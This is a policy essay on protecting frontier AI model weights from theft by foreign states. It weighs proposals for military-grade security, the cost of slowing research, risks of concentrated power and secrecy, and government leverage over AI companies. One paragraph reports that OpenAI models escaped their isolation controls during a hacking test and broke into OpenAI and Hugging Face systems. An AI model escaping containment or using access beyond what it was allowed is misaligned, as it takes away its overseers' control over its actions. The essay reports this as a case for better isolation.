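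The government may also have a stronger tool in export controls. An executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaims any power to require licences for new models, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini says this does not rule out export controls. A model with advanced hacking abilities would be a strong candidate for them. An earlier export rule covered some model weights until the administration rescinded it in 2025.

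| Proposal | Main requirement | Who pays | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Military-grade protection for research, training and use | Left open | NSA or a similar body |
| Nevo | Tools and buildings that make SL5 possible | Mostly the government | NSA, Cyber Command and CIA |
| Institute for Progress | Security commitments in return for power and permits | Companies, with public help for energy | The government, as a condition of help |
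| Guo and Tomlinson | Nothing compulsory | Companies that adopt the advice | Nobody |
| White House accord | Internal controls, with theft not yet clearly included | Companies | Auditors hired by the companies |

### The argument the proposals share

The proposals that would go beyond voluntary promises rest on roughly the same argument:

1. Capable states will try to steal frontier models or the methods behind them.
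2. A successful theft would do grave harm.
3. Strong protection can prevent many thefts, or at least delay them.
4. The benefit is greater than the cost in lost speed.
5. Companies will not provide this protection without government help or pressure.

Someone who rejects any one of these has a reason to oppose a large programme, though perhaps not a small one.

### Will states try, and would it matter?

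States have a strong incentive to steal AI models. RAND's fourth class of attacker spends up to $10 million on an operation. If a stolen model were worth $1 billion to a state, a $10 million attempt would break even with a 1% chance of success. AI is also making attacks cheaper. In *Scaling Intelligence*, Nguyen cites the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude for 80 to 90% of the work of attacking about 30 targets.

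A state might still not make AI companies its top priority, particularly if it can distil their models instead. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China's leaders were probably not yet convinced enough of AI's importance to use their most extreme methods, but he predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and nobody has publicly shown that he was right. He expected American companies to lead by years if they kept their secrets, and Chinese developers have stayed much closer than that. Theft could explain this, but so could distillation, published research and good engineers.

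Rivals are close behind, which is also the best reason to doubt that stealing a model already on sale would do grave harm. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article, estimated that China was 7 to 10 months behind, and Lohn's more recent estimate was about half a year.

The Cipher Brief argues that the most valuable targets are models that companies have not released, including those that help with AI research. A thief could also distil a large stolen model into smaller ones that need fewer chips, partly avoiding American export controls. Aschenbrenner most fears that China will steal a model able to automate AI research just as the model starts to speed up progress. If such a model made research five times faster, a six-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and the theft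 could eliminate that lead in a day.

An attacker could do harm through sabotage, such as hiding a flaw in a model that the US military uses, even if the attacker's own models were equally good. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* goes further and claims that sabotage alone would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

AI models can also break into computer systems themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's own models escaped the controls meant to isolate them during a test of their hacking abilities. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Better isolation would therefore be useful even if no foreign state ever attacked.

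### Can anyone protect a file that people use every day?

Some people with experience of high-security systems think that no measures could protect a file in daily use against a leading state's best spies for two years. Every employee, supplier and update gives the spies another chance to steal it. Some of RAND's experts agreed, and IAPS acknowledges that foreign hackers often breach even high-security government systems.

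IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise several terabytes or pass them on in conversation. Compression weakens this advantage but does not remove it. Training methods are easier to pass on, but Aschenbrenner thinks companies can protect those too, because probably only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough. He points to trading firms that keep their profitable methods secret even though an employee could explain them to a competitor in an hour.

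Protection may be worthwhile even if it eventually fails. Suppose a top-priority operation has a steady 40% chance of success per year. It would succeed within two years 64% of the time, which supports the sceptics, but within six months only about 23% of the time. The six-month figure matters more if a model is far ahead of its rivals for only that long. Attackers below RAND's top class are also much more numerous, so a facility that could not stop a leading state's best operation might still stop nearly everyone else.

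A more practical worry is that companies would find real isolation too inconvenient, adopt a weaker version and call it equivalent. Shortly before its ASL-3 standard took effect, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers, which shows how easily a company can narrow a requirement. Nevo's quarterly attacks are a good answer because they test whether the defences work, whatever the company calls them. The government would need to keep control of these attacks, unlike the nuclear regulator's mock attacks, which plant owners will soon run themselves.

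### How much speed is worth giving up?

Aschenbrenner argues that the United States would do better to advance at 90% of its present speed and keep its secrets than to advance at full speed while China steals everything. This is persuasive if China does steal everything and would progress slowly without the theft, but the comparison is much closer if theft provides only a small part of China's progress.

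Suppose security slows American research by a share *s* of its present pace, while theft has been adding *g* to the rival's pace, measured the same way. Complete protection against theft then helps the American lead only if *g* is greater than *s*. If security slows research by 15%, the middle case for the campus, and theft has been adding 25% to the rival's pace, protection lengthens the lead by 1.2 months a year. If theft has been adding only 5%, protection shortens the lead by 1.2 months a year.

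A single theft of model weights could erase the whole five-month lead in one night. Losing that lead through a 15% slowdown would take almost three years.

Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown also seems too low for the measures he demands. If several people had to approve every piece of code, nearly all research would have to wait for approval, and the slowdown could be closer to the 30% in the high case. The SL5 draft requires approval mainly inside the weight enclave, so a 10% slowdown fits it better than it fits his measures.

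Safety researchers would lose time too. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that security against state attackers would slow safety research "a lot". Aschenbrenner argues that a secure lead of one or two years would leave time for safety, while a lead of one or two months would not. A safety team working 30% more slowly for a year would still do 8.4 months of full-speed work. But this helps only if the lead lasts that long and the company uses it for safety work instead of moving on to the next model.

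Nevo, like the SL5 draft, would avoid much of the problem by preparing the tools and buildings first and applying the stricter rules later. Aschenbrenner argues that gradual preparation would be less painful than a sudden crackdown, and the ten-month stand-down at Los Alamos supports his claim.

### Would companies do it by themselves?

Companies already have good reasons to protect models that cost them hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and OpenAI has hired from the CIA without any law requiring it. But if security stays voluntary, careful companies would slow down first. If one company accepted a 15% slowdown for two years to improve its security and an equally advanced competitor did not, the first company would end up 3.6 months behind, and the most valuable model would belong to the company with weaker security.

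A rule for all companies would largely solve this, as would the Institute for Progress's trade if the benefits were large enough. The rule could take effect at different times for different companies. Suppose it applied to a company once its model reached a certain level of ability, and the leader reached that level five months before its nearest competitor. The leader would lose about three weeks of its lead, which seems tolerable. A rule that permanently exempted a company because it had promised less would be much more damaging.

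OpenAI now says that governments should require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. One could read this as proof that companies will improve security without a rule, or as an attempt to burden smaller competitors. It also fits the argument for a rule, since a company that wants better security but fears falling behind would ask for one.

Even a willing company needs some things that only a government has, including clearances and intelligence about who plans to steal from it. The Cipher Brief proposes modest help with these. Agencies would share threat warnings and publish voluntary guidelines, and the president would designate AI a critical infrastructure sector, with one agency responsible for supporting it. This would be cheap and carry few risks, but it goes less far than Belfield's proposal and would not make an unwilling company spend money.

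*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that companies report their security to the government, which could gradually make the rules stricter and send inspectors. The government could deny large numbers of advanced chips to a company that refused. This would be a powerful threat because every frontier developer needs those chips, and it would apply even to companies that don't want government contracts.

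### Concentrated power

A government programme could be dangerous even if the five-step argument is right. If the best models were in government-owned buildings, the president and a few officials might be able to use them first, out of sight of the courts and the press. The danger is greatest with what some people in Washington have called a "Manhattan Project for AGI", a national project to build AI that can do most of what people can. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that setting up and securing such a project would not be easy. It is based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including constitutional lawyers and former government hackers.

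Belfield prefers a partnership among companies, the United States and its allies. He thinks this could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project led by one state or by big technology companies. More governments would have to agree before anyone could misuse the models, but spies would also have more people and buildings to target. He thinks the institutions he proposes may take years or decades to build, so they would probably arrive too late for the next few generations of models.

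A more immediate safeguard would be to separate ownership of the building from control of the model. The government could guard the building, while the company and an independent body would both have to approve any unusual use of the weights. The two-person rule and tamper-proof logs could then restrain officials and chief executives as well as spies. Without such limits, the security measures that keep thieves out would also help a small group inside hide what it was doing.

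### Scrutiny and whistleblowers

Secrecy about AI policy has already grown without any SCIFs. The June executive order asks developers to submit powerful models for review before release, but the government uses a classified process to decide which models qualify. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), this may limit transparency and let the government widen its reviews without telling the public. Two months later the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. In October the administration still had not published its framework for AI models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the framework a de facto licensing system.

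Classification would make poor security easier to hide because it can turn an employee who warns the public into a criminal. The public learned about OpenAI's 2023 break-in from a newspaper. If the details had been classified, a source might have risked prison by talking to the reporter. The CIA's experience with DevLAN suggests that secret networks are often poorly secured.

The Future of Life Institute asked for an AI whistleblower programme and official rules on which security incidents companies must always report. *Radical Optionality* recommends legal protection for employees who report dangers to the public or national security, along with secure channels for their reports. A channel is of little use if it leads back to the agency responsible for the mistake, so staff should also be able to go to a congressional committee or an inspector general with the clearance to read the evidence.

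The government could also classify less. An enemy would benefit from knowing where the alarms are, but usually not from knowing that a model failed a safety test or that a company failed an inspection. Publishing such results, after a delay if necessary, would keep some pressure on companies. Nguyen considers an open system's ability to examine itself a strategic advantage over China, and hiding the programme's failures would sacrifice some of it.

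### Leverage over companies

A company that needs the government's permission to open its laboratory may find it hard to refuse the government's other demands. This dependence would matter in disputes like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic asked for assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

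On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). A month earlier, a federal court in California had found that a similar designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case.

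If the Pentagon had also accredited Anthropic's buildings and granted its researchers' security clearances, it could have threatened to stop the company's research as well as its government sales. Officials would not have needed to make the threat openly, because a slow clearance or a failed inspection can look like ordinary caution.

But the government already has a lot of leverage. In June 2026 it took two of America's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, apparently discussing the same decision, says the government acted after a tip from another company and before its own classified testing process could have begun. A government memorandum of 6 June also allows agencies to end contracts with suppliers whose repeated conduct conflicts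 with its policies, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

This weakens the objection somewhat, because refusing government protection would not keep a company independent. It also makes the design of any new programme more important. The agency that inspects companies should not also buy their models, so the Department of Energy would be a better choice than the Pentagon if the department was not a major customer itself. The law should set the security criteria and deadlines for decisions, and should let companies appeal to a judge who can see classified evidence. A company that failed an inspection should normally get time to fix the problem before losing access to its own models.

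### A slowdown or a faster race

Better security could make it easier for the United States to slow down AI development if models became too dangerous. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of China and wants to spend three of those months on safety. If its weights are secure, it will still be three months ahead afterwards. If China has already stolen the weights, the pause will leave the company three months behind, so it will probably not pause. Two countries that agreed to slow down together would have a similar problem, because either could cheat by stealing from the other.

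Others fear that treating AI as a military secret would speed up the race. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his account of national security makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. A government that believes it is in a decisive contest will take greater risks, and its rival will notice. The AI Action Plan opens by saying the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In its comments on the plan, the think tank CNAS (2025) warned that "words matter" and saw a tension in calling publicly for dominance.

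Secrecy can itself alarm a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. If American AI researchers suddenly disappeared into guarded buildings, China might draw a similar conclusion and spend more on its own AI and on spying.

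Guarding model weights should alarm a rival less than hiding the whole research programme. China already assumes that American companies protect their best models, and better security is not evidence that the United States is preparing an attack. A secret national project would be much harder to distinguish from a weapons programme. The United States could reduce suspicion by announcing what kinds of models it was protecting and sharing safety results that would not help anyone build a more capable model.

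A treaty would require more than this, because each side would want to check what the other's computers were doing. The radio shielding and air gaps that stop spies would also block many of an inspector's instruments. Governments that might one day want a treaty should therefore plan for inspection before they build, for instance by including a monitoring room that both sides can examine. Adding the room later could mean opening a sealed building after its owner had spent years coming to trust its security.
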